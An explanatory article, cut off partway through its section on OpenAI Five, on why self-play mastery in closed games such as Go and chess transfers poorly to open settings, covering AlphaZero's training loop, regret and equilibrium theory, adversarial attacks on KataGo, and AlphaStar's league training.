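# Why self-play mastery in closed games transfers poorly to open environments

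## Self-play, imitation and what makes a game closed

Self-play trains an artificial intelligence (AI) system by having it play against or alongside current or past copies of itself. Arthur Samuel's checkers programs used a form of it in the 1950s, and backgammon programs followed. It became widely known between 2015 and 2017, when DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built programs that beat the best human players at the board game Go, and then a successor that reached a higher level without studying human games. Related methods produced superhuman play in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and poker. Researchers have since applied self-play to video games, cooperative card games, driving, robots and language models, with mixed results. Much of the difference seems to come from features that are built into board games.

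### Learning from people and learning from copies

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. In modern systems it is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts. In imitation learning, the policy learns to reproduce recorded behaviour of humans or other experts. In reinforcement learning, the policy acts, receives a numerical score called the reward, and shifts towards actions that led to higher scores. In self-play, copies of the policy act as the other players, and the training is normally a kind of reinforcement learning.

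AlphaGo, DeepMind's first Go program, used both imitation and self-play. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained a network to imitate human players, using 30 million positions from an online Go server. In positions it had not seen, the network predicted the human player's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system. They then had a copy of this network play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. The reward was +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and zero at every step before the game ended. After this second stage, the copy won more than 80% of its games against the original imitation network.

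The imitation stage trains a network to match human moves whether or not they win, while the self-play stage trains it to win. Work on driving shows that imitation errors can also compound when a small mistake leads to a situation absent from the recordings. Even so, Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo's look-ahead search gave better results when the human-trained network suggested candidate moves than when the stronger self-play network did. They thought this was presumably because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. Plaat (2020) recalls in *Learning to Play* that experts had expected grandmaster-level play to be at least ten years away.

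*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo trained without human games. The program started from random play and learned only from games against itself, playing 4.9 million in about three days. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

That score does not isolate the value of human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. Two changes in its design each added around 600 points of Elo, a rating scale on which a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 75% of games. For a cleaner comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict expert moves. It was stronger at first, but the self-taught player overtook it within 24 hours while remaining worse at predicting experts' moves. They also matched a larger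 AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, against AlphaGo Master, which used the same basic method but started from human games and had some hand-made features. AlphaGo Zero won 89 games to 11. So human examples were unnecessary in Go, and may have held the program back. The self-taught player also played less like a person, which doesn't matter for winning at Go but can be a serious handicap when the program has a human partner.

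### The AlphaZero loop

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) generalised the method into AlphaZero, which plays chess and shogi as well as Go. AlphaZero's training repeats four steps.

1. The network takes in a position and puts out two things: a probability for each possible move, **p**, and an estimate *v* of the final result, where +1 is a win, 0 a draw and −1 a loss.
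2. Before every move the program runs a look-ahead search, 800 simulated lines of play during training. Each line follows moves that have led to good positions so far, with a bonus for moves that the network rates as likely and that the search has seldom tried. Where a line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and that value counts towards every move on the way there. The share of visits that each move receives gives a second set of move probabilities, **π**.
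3. The program picks moves for both sides according to **π** until the game ends. The rules then give the result, *z*.
4. Training adjusts the network so that *v* comes closer to *z* and **p** comes closer to **π**. The quantity it reduces is (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖², in which the last term merely keeps the parameters θ from growing large.

The loop improves play because **π** is usually better than **p**. The search looks ahead, which gives the network a somewhat stronger player to copy. A better network then guides the search to better lines and evaluates the positions at their ends more accurately, which improves **π** again. In AlphaGo Zero, which used nearly the same loop, adding search to the network raised its Elo rating from 3,055 to 5,185.

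AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72 of its 100 games against Stockfish, a world-champion chess program. Against Elmo, the leading shogi program, it won 90, drew two and lost eight. The only knowledge it was given was the rules and a few settings drawn from them, such as the typical number of legal moves. Its search used the rules to determine which position followed from each move, when a game was over and who had won. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues described their approach as most directly applicable to zero-sum games of perfect information, in which both players see everything.

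### Why a copy is a safe opponent in a zero-sum game

For one class of games, there is a mathematical reason to expect that a program that has only played itself will learn habits that also work against other opponents.

A game is zero-sum if one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. In a two-player zero-sum game, each side has a minimax strategy, which guarantees the best result it can get against the worst possible opponent. If both sides play minimax strategies, neither can gain by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. The minimax player needs no knowledge of the opponent. An unfamiliar opponent who departs from equilibrium play cannot push the minimax player's expected result below the guaranteed level, and may well do worse. Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of this ideal, as the amount a best-responding opponent can gain against it.

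Self-play is linked to minimax by regret. A player's regret over a series of rounds is the score that the best fixed strategy would have earned against the opponent's actual play, minus the player's actual score. If both players' regret per round shrinks towards zero, their average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium. The MIT lecture notes *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2023) give the theorem for one-shot games, and *Computational Game Solving* (2021) extends it to games played move by move.

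The proof takes a few lines. Let *u*(*x*, *y*) be the first player's expected payoff when the first player uses strategy *x* and the second uses *y*. The second player receives −*u*(*x*, *y*). Over *T* rounds the two regrets are

- first player: max over *x* of Σ *u*(*x*, *y*ₜ), minus Σ *u*(*x*ₜ, *y*ₜ)
- second player: Σ *u*(*x*ₜ, *y*ₜ), minus the min over *y* of Σ *u*(*x*ₜ, *y*)

When the two players' regrets are added, the sum Σ *u*(*x*ₜ, *y*ₜ) cancels, because what one player won the other lost. Dividing the remainder by *T* gives the duality gap, which is the most anyone could earn against the second player's average strategy minus the least the first player's average strategy could earn against anyone. *Optimism Without Regularization* (2025) uses this gap to measure distance from equilibrium; it is zero exactly when the two strategies are in equilibrium. If each player's regret after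 10,000 rounds is 100 points, the gap is 200 divided by 10,000, or 0.02 points a round. No opponent can then beat the value of the game by more than 0.02 points a round against either average strategy.

The guarantee applies to the average strategy over all of training, and the latest strategy can be very different. For example, suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors scores +1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The simplest form of self-play, starting with rock, replaces the policy each round with the best reply to the previous one, so it plays paper, then scissors, then rock again. Both players use the same policy, so every round is a tie.

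| Round | Latest strategy | Average so far (rock, paper, scissors) | Exploitability of the latest | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | paper | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 3 | scissors | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | rock | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 5 | paper | 2/5, 2/5, 1/5 | 1 | 1/5 |
| 6 | scissors | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | rock | 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 1 | 0.01 |

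After a hundred rounds the latest policy is as bad as the first, since an opponent who plays paper beats it every time, but the average policy has settled near one third for each move, which is the minimax strategy. The regret sum is consistent with this. Each player has scored 0, and always playing paper would have won 34 rounds and lost 33, so each side's regret is 1 and the gap is 2/100, or 0.01 for each side.

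More refined learning rules behave similarly. In fictitious play, each player replies to the opponent's average play so far. Robinson proved in 1951 that these averages converge in two-player zero-sum games (recounted in *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs*, 2025), but the strategies themselves may keep cycling. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) proves that they do in a large family of enlarged rock-paper-scissors games, both for fictitious play and for gradient descent, the standard method of training networks. Bailey and Piliouras showed that under multiplicative weights, another popular rule, the current strategies drift away from a mixed equilibrium towards the extremes. *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with No Regret Learning* (2020) starts from their result. As of late 2026, researchers are still studying when the latest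 strategy does converge, and *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (2026) is one recent example.

The practical remedy is to keep old versions in the pool of opponents. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* that training against only the latest copy works in transitive games, where A beating B and B beating C implies that A beats C, but can cycle among strategies in other games. AlphaGo trained its policy against earlier versions for a related reason, to keep it from overfitting to one version. AlphaGo Zero used a new network to generate games only after it had won more than 55% of 400 games against the best network so far. AlphaZero dropped both precautions and used the latest network.

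So the theorem does not strictly cover AlphaZero, because nobody showed that its regret was low, and the program that played Stockfish used a final network with search rather than an average over earlier versions. It did have the advantage of playing perfect-information games, which have an optimal way to play that needs no random mixing, so there was no one-third balance to miss. AlphaGo Zero's rating rose smoothly, without the oscillations its developers had expected from earlier work. But a smooth rating curve is weaker evidence than low exploitability, because it records results only against particular opponents and does not show weaknesses that none of them test.

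### Where the guarantee ends

Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who had earlier built superhuman poker programs, argued in a 2025 podcast interview, Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, that a minimax policy is no longer useful outside two-player zero-sum games. Go is such a game, so self-play converges to a minimax policy, which is what one wants there. Brown was responding to the many people who expect language models to repeat AlphaGo's history. AlphaGo learned first from human games and then added search, much as language models learned first from human text and now spend extra computation reasoning before they answer. The remaining step would be self-play, which took Go programs far beyond human ability.

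Even in two-player poker, where a minimax policy will not lose to anyone in the long run, it wins less from a weak player than a policy that targets the weakness. In rock-paper-scissors, against somebody who always throws rock, playing each move a third of the time breaks even on average, while always playing paper earns a point every round but can be exploited in turn. Brown said that poker developers chose the safe approach, partly because programs of the mid-2010s needed about 10,000 hands to profile an opponent whom a human expert could read in a dozen. When he moved on to Diplomacy, a seven-player game of negotiation, safe play was no longer good enough, because a player needs allies and has to adapt to how they play.

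Self-play's guarantee for two-player zero-sum games does not extend to games with more players or with payoffs that do not sum to zero, because the cancellation in the proof fails. Low regret then leads only to a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play in which no player would have done better by committing in advance to one fixed action. This result covers only players who learned together. For example, if two drivers must each choose a side of the road, one training run may settle on the left and another on the right. Every driver has zero regret, but drivers from different runs would crash on the same road. Agents trained by self-play in the card game Hanabi form similar private conventions, and so play badly with partners they did not train with.

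In Brown's other example, one model poses mathematics problems and another tries to solve them, with the poser scoring when the solver fails. This contest is two-player and zero-sum, so the theorem applies, and self-play may well converge on good play. But the poser can win by asking for the product of two 30-digit numbers, which is hard for the solver and of no interest to anyone. The models would then be playing well at a game that nobody wanted them to master. The problem is how the game is scored, which no result about equilibria can fix.

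Self-play can succeed without a strict guarantee, as AlphaZero did. Brown concluded only that self-play becomes harder outside two-player zero-sum games, mainly because someone must first decide what to optimise.

### Four properties of a closed game

Go, chess and shogi are closed games, meaning that they can be simulated exactly with little compute, the rules determine the score, equilibrium play is safe against any opponent, and training covers the situations that the system meets in use.

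The program needs the simulator both to generate games and to look ahead within each one. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours of training. Played one after another at an hour each, those games would take about 5,000 years. The simulator also represents chess exactly, so what the program learns applies unchanged to a game on a physical board. MuZero, a successor from 2019, planned its moves with a learned model instead of supplied rules, but its training games still ran on an exact simulator. No such simulator exists for traffic, conversation or physical work.

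When a game is scored by its rules, a short program can compute the result, and persuasion can't affect it. Even Go needed a small adjustment to meet this standard, because under ordinary human scoring the result is not well defined if play stops before the borders of each side's territory are complete. DeepMind therefore trained with the Tromp-Taylor rules, which give every final position a definite score. No comparable rules exist for scoring a helpful answer or a considerate lane change.

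Brown's argument concerns the safety of equilibrium play. That safety depends on the game having two players with opposed interests, and it is lost as soon as a player can benefit from a partner's cooperation.

Coverage is the hardest property to check, and even Go has it only in part. A player has around 250 legal moves at each turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, so a program can meet only a tiny fraction of the possible positions, and self-play mostly visits the ones its own style of play leads to. AlphaGo Zero widened the range by choosing the first 30 moves of each training game partly at random and by adding noise to the search. The minimax guarantee assumes a strategy that is sound in every position, including those that no sensible copy of the program would enter. Adversaries later beat the superhuman Go program KataGo by steering it into such positions.

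An open environment lacks known rules, an exact simulator or a computed outcome. Cooperative card games have all three, but equilibrium play is still not safe in them. The cases range from KataGo to multiplayer negotiation, driving, robots and language models that write their own exercises. Each lacks at least one of the four properties, or has it only in part, so each is a test of what happens when that property fails.

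### What counts as transfer

Transfer means performance under conditions not met in training. The claim that self-play transfers poorly is too vague to test unless we specify which conditions have changed.

A program can face a new opponent in the same game it trained on. AlphaZero passed a demanding test of this kind by beating Stockfish, which it had never trained against. It also won 100-game matches against Stockfish from each of the 12 openings most popular with human players, so its strength did not depend on reaching the positions it usually played. But a program can do well against strong conventional opponents and still do badly against one built to find its weaknesses.

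Unlike a minimax policy, which can ignore who its opponent is, a cooperative policy has to fit its partner's habits. Past success with copies of itself gives little assurance that it will fit a new person's habits.

A change of rules can be slight or total. AlphaGo Zero trained under Tromp-Taylor scoring and played its evaluation matches under Chinese rules, a change too small to cause problems. At the other extreme, Silver and colleagues trained a separate AlphaZero for each of their three games. The learning algorithm carried over from Go to chess, which was an important result, but they did not try to transfer the trained Go policy. Reports that self-play "generalises" often confuse the algorithm with the policy it produces.

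Even the aim changes when a system is given a different task, such as a language model that trains on games and then takes a mathematics test. The aim may stay the same when a system moves from a simulator to the physical world, but friction, delay, sensor noise and wear will differ from those in the simulator.

In *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement of the program, Silver and Hassabis (2017) hoped that similar techniques would help with other structured problems, such as protein folding, energy use and the search for new materials. They hoped to apply the algorithm rather than the trained Go policy, and each problem would need its own simulator and score before self-play could start.

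## How a superhuman Go program loses to weak opponents

KataGo is the strongest publicly available Go program. David Wu released it in 2019, and it learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero does. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent that beats KataGo in 97% of games but that a novice can beat. KataGo faced the same rules, board and task as in its training, but a different opponent.

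### Training against a frozen copy

Wang and colleagues trained a new network, the adversary, by having it play against a copy of KataGo whose parameters stayed fixed. They trained it only on its own moves, so it learned to exploit this opponent rather than imitate it. They assumed that an attacker can run KataGo's network on any position but cannot read its parameters, so the adversary's own parameters started out random. Since a random player loses every game to a strong one, they first trained the adversary against early versions of KataGo that used no search, then against later versions, and then gradually increased KataGo's search.

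Go programmers measure search in visits, each roughly one simulated line of play. Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo surpasses the best humans at somewhat more than 128 visits a move. The adversary used 600, with one change to the usual search method. A program normally uses its own network to predict its opponent's replies, which makes sense when the opponent is a copy of itself, but the adversary used KataGo's network.

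The first adversary won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, since a game of Go ends when both players pass. KataGo, playing without search, passed in positions where it was behind under the computer scoring rules but estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. Training this adversary took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing early, which stopped the trick completely, and trained a second adversary, which found an unrelated weakness.

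The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo's strongest network of mid-2022 at 4,096 visits. More search made KataGo only somewhat harder to beat. The adversary still won 82% of 50 games at one million visits and 72% of 50 games at ten million, where one move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and one million games compared with KataGo's 57 million.

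Wang and colleagues also put the adversary on a public Go server for a month. After more than 2,300 games, it ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice's level. So the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and ordinary amateurs beat the adversary. Earlier theoretical work had suggested that rock-paper-scissors cycles like this one should largely disappear from games like Go as players get stronger.

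### The cyclic attack

In Go, connected stones of one colour form a group. The opponent captures the group by occupying every empty point next to it. In the attack, the opponent leads KataGo to build a large group in a closed loop and then captures that group.

In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, the adversary opened poorly, and KataGo, playing black, estimated its chances of winning at above 90% before move 10. At move 20 the adversary began a small group in one quarter of the board that looked certain to die, and KataGo surrounded it with a loop of stones. From move 74 the adversary slowly encircled that loop, taking more than 100 moves, while KataGo left many of these moves unanswered and built up a huge lead elsewhere. Until move 189 KataGo could have saved the loop with a simple move that a person with a few months' experience might find. It did not, and lost the loop and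 the game. In games like this, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned the attack from the adversary's game records and then played it without computer help. Pelrine set up a small group as bait, let the program surround it, encircled the program's loop, and secured enough of the remaining board for the capture to decide the game. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games this way against the strongest program then available on the server. Pelrine also won after giving that program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. The same method beat Leela Zero, another self-trained program, at 100,000 visits. The trained adversary won only 6% of its games against Leela Zero, which it had never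 trained against, but even the best human players hardly ever beat that program.

### Three attempts at a defence

Wu responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against the latest network, even at 32 visits. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

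Wu, posting as lightvector in the forum discussion *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, explained why the repair was slow. The network had mostly improved on positions a few moves before the capture. Lessons about the capture have to spread backwards, through successive networks, to the earlier positions where the group can still escape.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). Their results appear below, with each attacker's total training computation as a share of its victim's. They used a higher estimate of KataGo's computation than Wang and colleagues did, so the original attacker's share is 10% here.

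| Version attacked | Attacker | Victim's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| December 2023, trained on attack positions | "gift" | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023, trained on attack positions | retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023, trained on attack positions | retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
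| May 2024, trained on more attack positions | new cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024, trained on more attack positions | new cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | ninth-round cyclic | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | ninth-round cyclic | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | separately trained cyclic | 512 | 81% | under 5% |
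| Vision transformer | retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

Training on positions from an attack works well against that attack. In February 2024 Wu added positions from the two attackers that had beaten the December network. By May one attacker's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the other's from 91% to zero. But Tseng and colleagues then trained an older cyclic attacker for another 293 GPU-days, compared with more than 41,000 for the KataGo network it faced, and it won most of its games even at 65,536 visits.

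The "gift" attack exploits a different weakness. KataGo gives up two stones, apparently because it predicts that it can take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. In the comments on *Beyond the Board*, an online summary of this research, Wu wrote that similar shapes are common in normal games, where the rule makes no difference. When he changed the repetition rule in these positions, the network's predictions stayed the same. His best guess was that the network had overgeneralised from the many cases where the rule is irrelevant.

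For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and the attacker in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and then the attacker trained against the updated KataGo. KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against each attacker at 256 visits, but the attacker usually found another variant of the cyclic attack. Human players would find these variants similar and equally easy to stop.

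The researchers also trained a separate attacker that had never played the intermediate versions. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the nine rounds had made some attacks harder. The rounds also appear to have weakened KataGo's ordinary play, since the undefended 2022 network beat the final defended one in 66% of games.

The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. Each layer of a convolutional network mainly combines information from neighbouring points. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe that fails on large loops. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board within a single layer. Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch by self-play, and it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits. A retrained cyclic attacker beat it in 78% of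 games.

This attacker won using more than four times its victim's computation. But the original adversary, a novice-level player trained only against convolutional networks, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits without further training, so the two kinds of network evidently share the weakness.

Nobody appears to have published a complete defence since. Tseng and colleagues mention parallel work on a hybrid of the two designs, which was more robust but still misjudged some cyclic positions. In 2026 KataGo adopted a transformer design. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, an announcement by a company that sells Go analysis, reports stronger play and fewer misreadings in complicated fights. It seems to be an open question whether the new networks withstand a freshly trained cyclic attacker, and the earlier transformer gives little reason to assume they do.

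KataGo is clearly strong in normal play. According to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), Shin, the world's strongest professional, received two extra stones and more time when he played it in 2026. He won two of the three games, apparently by ordinary play.

### Is self-play to blame?

Since the transformer also failed, Tseng and colleagues named self-play as a likely remaining cause. An equally strong opponent that judges positions the same way may give the program little reason to explore. If both copies wrongly rate a loop as safe, neither will try to capture it, and the game's result will not expose the mistake. To discover the attack, one copy would have to play a hundred moves of a plan that its own network rates as losing.

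Wu's account is compatible with this. He wrote under *Beyond the Board* that cyclic groups are rare in self-play, so the network has too little data to learn them well. There are also an enormous number of kinds, depending on the size of the loop, the state of the group inside it and how many empty points each side has left. In an earlier discussion, *Go has been un-solved*, he was more than 70% confident that the cause was a combination of scarce data and convolutional networks. A simple method of passing counts of empty points from stone to stone would be right in more than 99.9% of cases, so training would hardly push the network towards a better one. The transformer result counts against the convolutional part of that explanation, but not against the part about scarce data.

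The evidence does not show that self-play in particular is responsible, however. Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that the fault may lie in deep learning more generally, and that a much deeper transformer might not have it. Testing whether self-play is the cause would require a comparison with an equally strong program trained some other way, and that experiment is missing. Training a program to imitate people would not obviously help, because cyclic groups are rare in normal games too. Self-play explains why KataGo encountered so few of these groups before 2022, but not why it learned so little from them afterwards. In the nine-round defence, it faced thousands of cyclic attacks from an opponent quite unlike itself and still failed to learn a general rule that amateurs pick up easily.

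### Strong play without equilibrium

These results don't contradict the theorem that low regret leads to equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, because KataGo did not meet the low-regret condition. If a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, a 97.3% win rate gives the adversary about 0.95 points a game, while a copy of KataGo facing the same network averages zero. Training had therefore not found a strategy that would have earned about 0.95 points a game more against that network than self-play did. This means KataGo's regret was far from zero, at least against its own latest version.

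The condition is very hard to meet in a game of this size. Go has roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions, and KataGo's 57 million games, at a few hundred moves each, contained around 10¹⁰. The program relies on its network to generalise to the rest, so it can become superhuman in the positions it reaches against copies of itself while remaining almost maximally exploitable. Nobody can compute a Go program's exact exploitability, because that would require finding the best possible strategy against it. A trained adversary gives only a lower bound, so a failed attack is weak evidence that the program is hard to exploit.

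Researchers can compute exploitability exactly in smaller games. For *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2026) wrote programs that do this for five games: a version of liar's dice, and four games based on tic-tac-toe or the connection game Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. They measure exploitability as half the duality gap, which equals the average score of a perfect opponent who plays each side half the time.

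They compared seven learning algorithms in 7,000 training runs. For each algorithm in each game, they ran 50 settings three times each, then ran the best five settings ten more times each. Three of the algorithms adapt methods that are proven to converge to equilibrium. One of these, PSRO, keeps a population of policies and repeatedly adds a new one trained to beat a mixture of the others. Another three are general-purpose reinforcement learning methods used in self-play, with limits on the size of each update and a bonus for keeping some randomness in the choice of moves.

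The general-purpose methods did at least as well as the rest in every game, and usually better. PPO, the most widely used of them, beat PSRO by 0.28 to 0.49 points a game in direct matches. A proof about the limit of endless training is evidently little help in predicting which algorithm will be least exploitable after ten million steps, the length of these runs. Self-play is not always the more exploitable choice, although Rudolph and colleagues stress that careless versions can fail completely in games with hidden information.

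Tseng and colleagues proposed training Go programs with PSRO or with the method behind DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego. They hoped that either method might discover cyclic attacks during training and remove the weakness. In the comparison by Rudolph and colleagues, neither method outperformed ordinary self-play.

That is a reason for caution, but it is not a refutation. The main danger in the small games is that a player becomes predictable or keeps cycling through the same strategies, whereas KataGo struggles in positions it almost never sees. Rudolph and colleagues also tested only the original form of PSRO, and early trials suggested that every algorithm would have kept improving with more training. A population of opponents might still help in a large game if some of them are trained to find weaknesses, as in the league that DeepMind built for StarCraft II.

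## StarCraft II and Dota 2, with and without human games to start from

StarCraft II and Dota 2 are real-time video games with professional competitions. Players cannot see most of what the other side is doing. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, first learned to imitate human games and then trained in a league of opponents, some of which were trained only to find its weaknesses. OpenAI Five, OpenAI's Dota program, started from random play. In 2019 both did very well against people they had never trained against. Each contest has two sides with opposed interests, so a minimax strategy exists, but the games are so large that a self-taught program may never get near it.

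### Why self-play can go in circles

In its simplest form, self-play counts a new version as progress if it beats the last one. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, worked out when that test is sufficient. Let φ(*v*, *w*) be agent *v*'s result against agent *w*, positive for a win. A game is transitive if every agent *v* has a rating *f*(*v*) such that φ(*v*, *w*) = *f*(*v*) − *f*(*w*). In a transitive game, if each version beats the one before, the ratings keep rising and the newest version beats all earlier ones. In a purely cyclic game, each agent's results average zero over all possible opponents, so an agent that improves against one opponent gets worse against another. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part.

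Colonel Blotto, one of their test games, has strong cycles. Each player secretly divides ten coins among three areas, takes an area by placing more coins there, and wins by taking more areas than the opponent. The division (5, 5, 0) beats (4, 3, 3), which beats (6, 2, 2), which beats (5, 5, 0). A learner that only has to beat its latest version could cycle through these three forever, winning every time. If it has to beat all three, it needs a new division, such as (0, 6, 4). That division loses to (1, 7, 2), so the pool of opponents has to keep growing.

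In Blotto and a related game, the final agent from self-play did worse than the populations that three other methods produced. But when Balduzzi and colleagues counted every agent produced during self-play, self-play slightly outperformed two of the three methods in Blotto. Earlier agents had evidently used good strategies that the final agent no longer used.

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, proposed that cycles matter less as players improve. They picture a game's strategies as a spinning top, where height is overall strength and width is the amount of cycling at that strength. The top is narrow at the bottom, because few strategies lose to everything, wide in the middle, and narrow again near the best play. The middle can be extremely wide. They proved that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, because players can use their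 early moves as signals and then win or lose in any pattern. A sensible person wouldn't play these strategies, but a program that starts from random play has nothing to steer it away from them.

This picture also suggests how large a pool of opponents should be. Suppose strategies fall into layers, and each layer beats everything below it. A learner keeps a fixed number of strategies and replaces one only when it finds a new strategy that beats them all. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that this process converges if the pool has at least as many strategies as the lowest layer it occupies. A learner that starts above the widest layer therefore needs a smaller pool, and imitating people is one way to start there. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021), a later analysis of online human games, supports the general shape of the layers and reports that simulated training converged when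 the starting pool had 50 or more strategies.

KataGo doesn't fit this picture well. It beats amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. This cycle puts all three in the same layer, which is far wider than one would expect near the top of the game.

### AlphaStar's imitation and league

In StarCraft II, each player gathers resources, builds an army and tries to destroy all the opponent's buildings. At each step, a player chooses an action type, the units to carry it out and a target, which gives about 10²⁶ possibilities. A game lasts around ten minutes and involves thousands of actions.

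In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) first trained a network to predict the actions in 971,000 games by players in the top 22%. They then refined it on 16,000 wins by much stronger players. This network alone ranked above 84% of human players.

Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training still used the human games in two ways. The policy was penalized when its action probabilities moved away from the imitation network's. In some games, it also received extra reward for following the opening, or the overall choice of units and buildings, from a randomly selected human game.

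The opponents came from a league with three kinds of agent:

- Main agents, one for each of the game's three races, were the ones that would eventually play people. They spent 35% of their games on ordinary self-play and 50% against past members of the league. The rest went mainly to past exploiters and to opponents they had forgotten how to beat.
- Main exploiters trained against the main agents alone. Once one of them beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, a frozen copy joined the league and the exploiter started again from the imitation network.
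- League exploiters trained against all past members, looking for strategies that nobody in the league could beat. They restarted from the imitation network a quarter of the time.

A main agent met a past opponent with probability proportional to (1 − *x*)ᵖ, where *x* is the agent's win rate against that opponent. With *p* = 2, an opponent it beats half the time comes up 25 times as often as one it beats 90% of the time. This reduces cycling, because an agent that drifts back into an old weakness soon meets the opponents that exploit it. The exploiters expose weaknesses that the main agents might never find in games against each other, and they don't need to be good all-round players to do it.

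The league's 12 agents trained for 44 days and produced almost 900 frozen players. Zhang and colleagues note that using three types of agent greatly increased the computation required.

Vinyals and colleagues tested what each part contributed in shorter experiments on one map with one race. Without human data, the program reached an Elo rating of 149, while the game's easiest built-in opponent scored 418. Imitation alone reached 936. Reinforcement learning from the imitation network raised this to 1,020. Adding the penalty for departing from human play raised it to 1,400, and adding the reward for following human strategies raised it to 1,540.

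They also compared ways of choosing opponents, with the human data in place and no exploiters:

| Opponents during training | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against any past version |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, hardest most often | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half latest version, half hardest past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Agents trained by plain self-play were nearly as strong as those trained with the mixture, but they lost the ability to beat some of their earlier versions. Adding main exploiters raised the rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The performance of the whole league when both sides choose their best mix of agents improved more, from 6% to 35% and then 62%. The league raised the rating much less than the human data did, and its main benefit was making the agents harder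 to exploit.

The full league shows the same division of labour. Among agents of one race, Vinyals and colleagues counted about three million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter, but only around 200 among main agents alone. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones and also improved against agents outside the league that followed particular human strategies, such as an early attack with flying units.

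AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players with each race on the game's public server, where opponents did not know they were facing it. This is good transfer to new opponents, but each final agent played only 30 games, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test did not measure how easily someone could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly. The game's publisher had changed the set of maps a few weeks earlier, and the team used only the four maps that remained from the old set rather than retrain. The result therefore does not show how AlphaStar would do on an unfamiliar map.

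### OpenAI Five's rewards, matches and surgery

In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy the main building in each other's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero. A game lasts about 45 minutes, during which the program makes about 20,000 decisions, typically choosing from between 8,000 and 80,000 available actions each time. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Berner, Brockman and colleagues used five copies of one network to play the five heroes, so no copy had an unfamiliar teammate in training or in the competitive matches.

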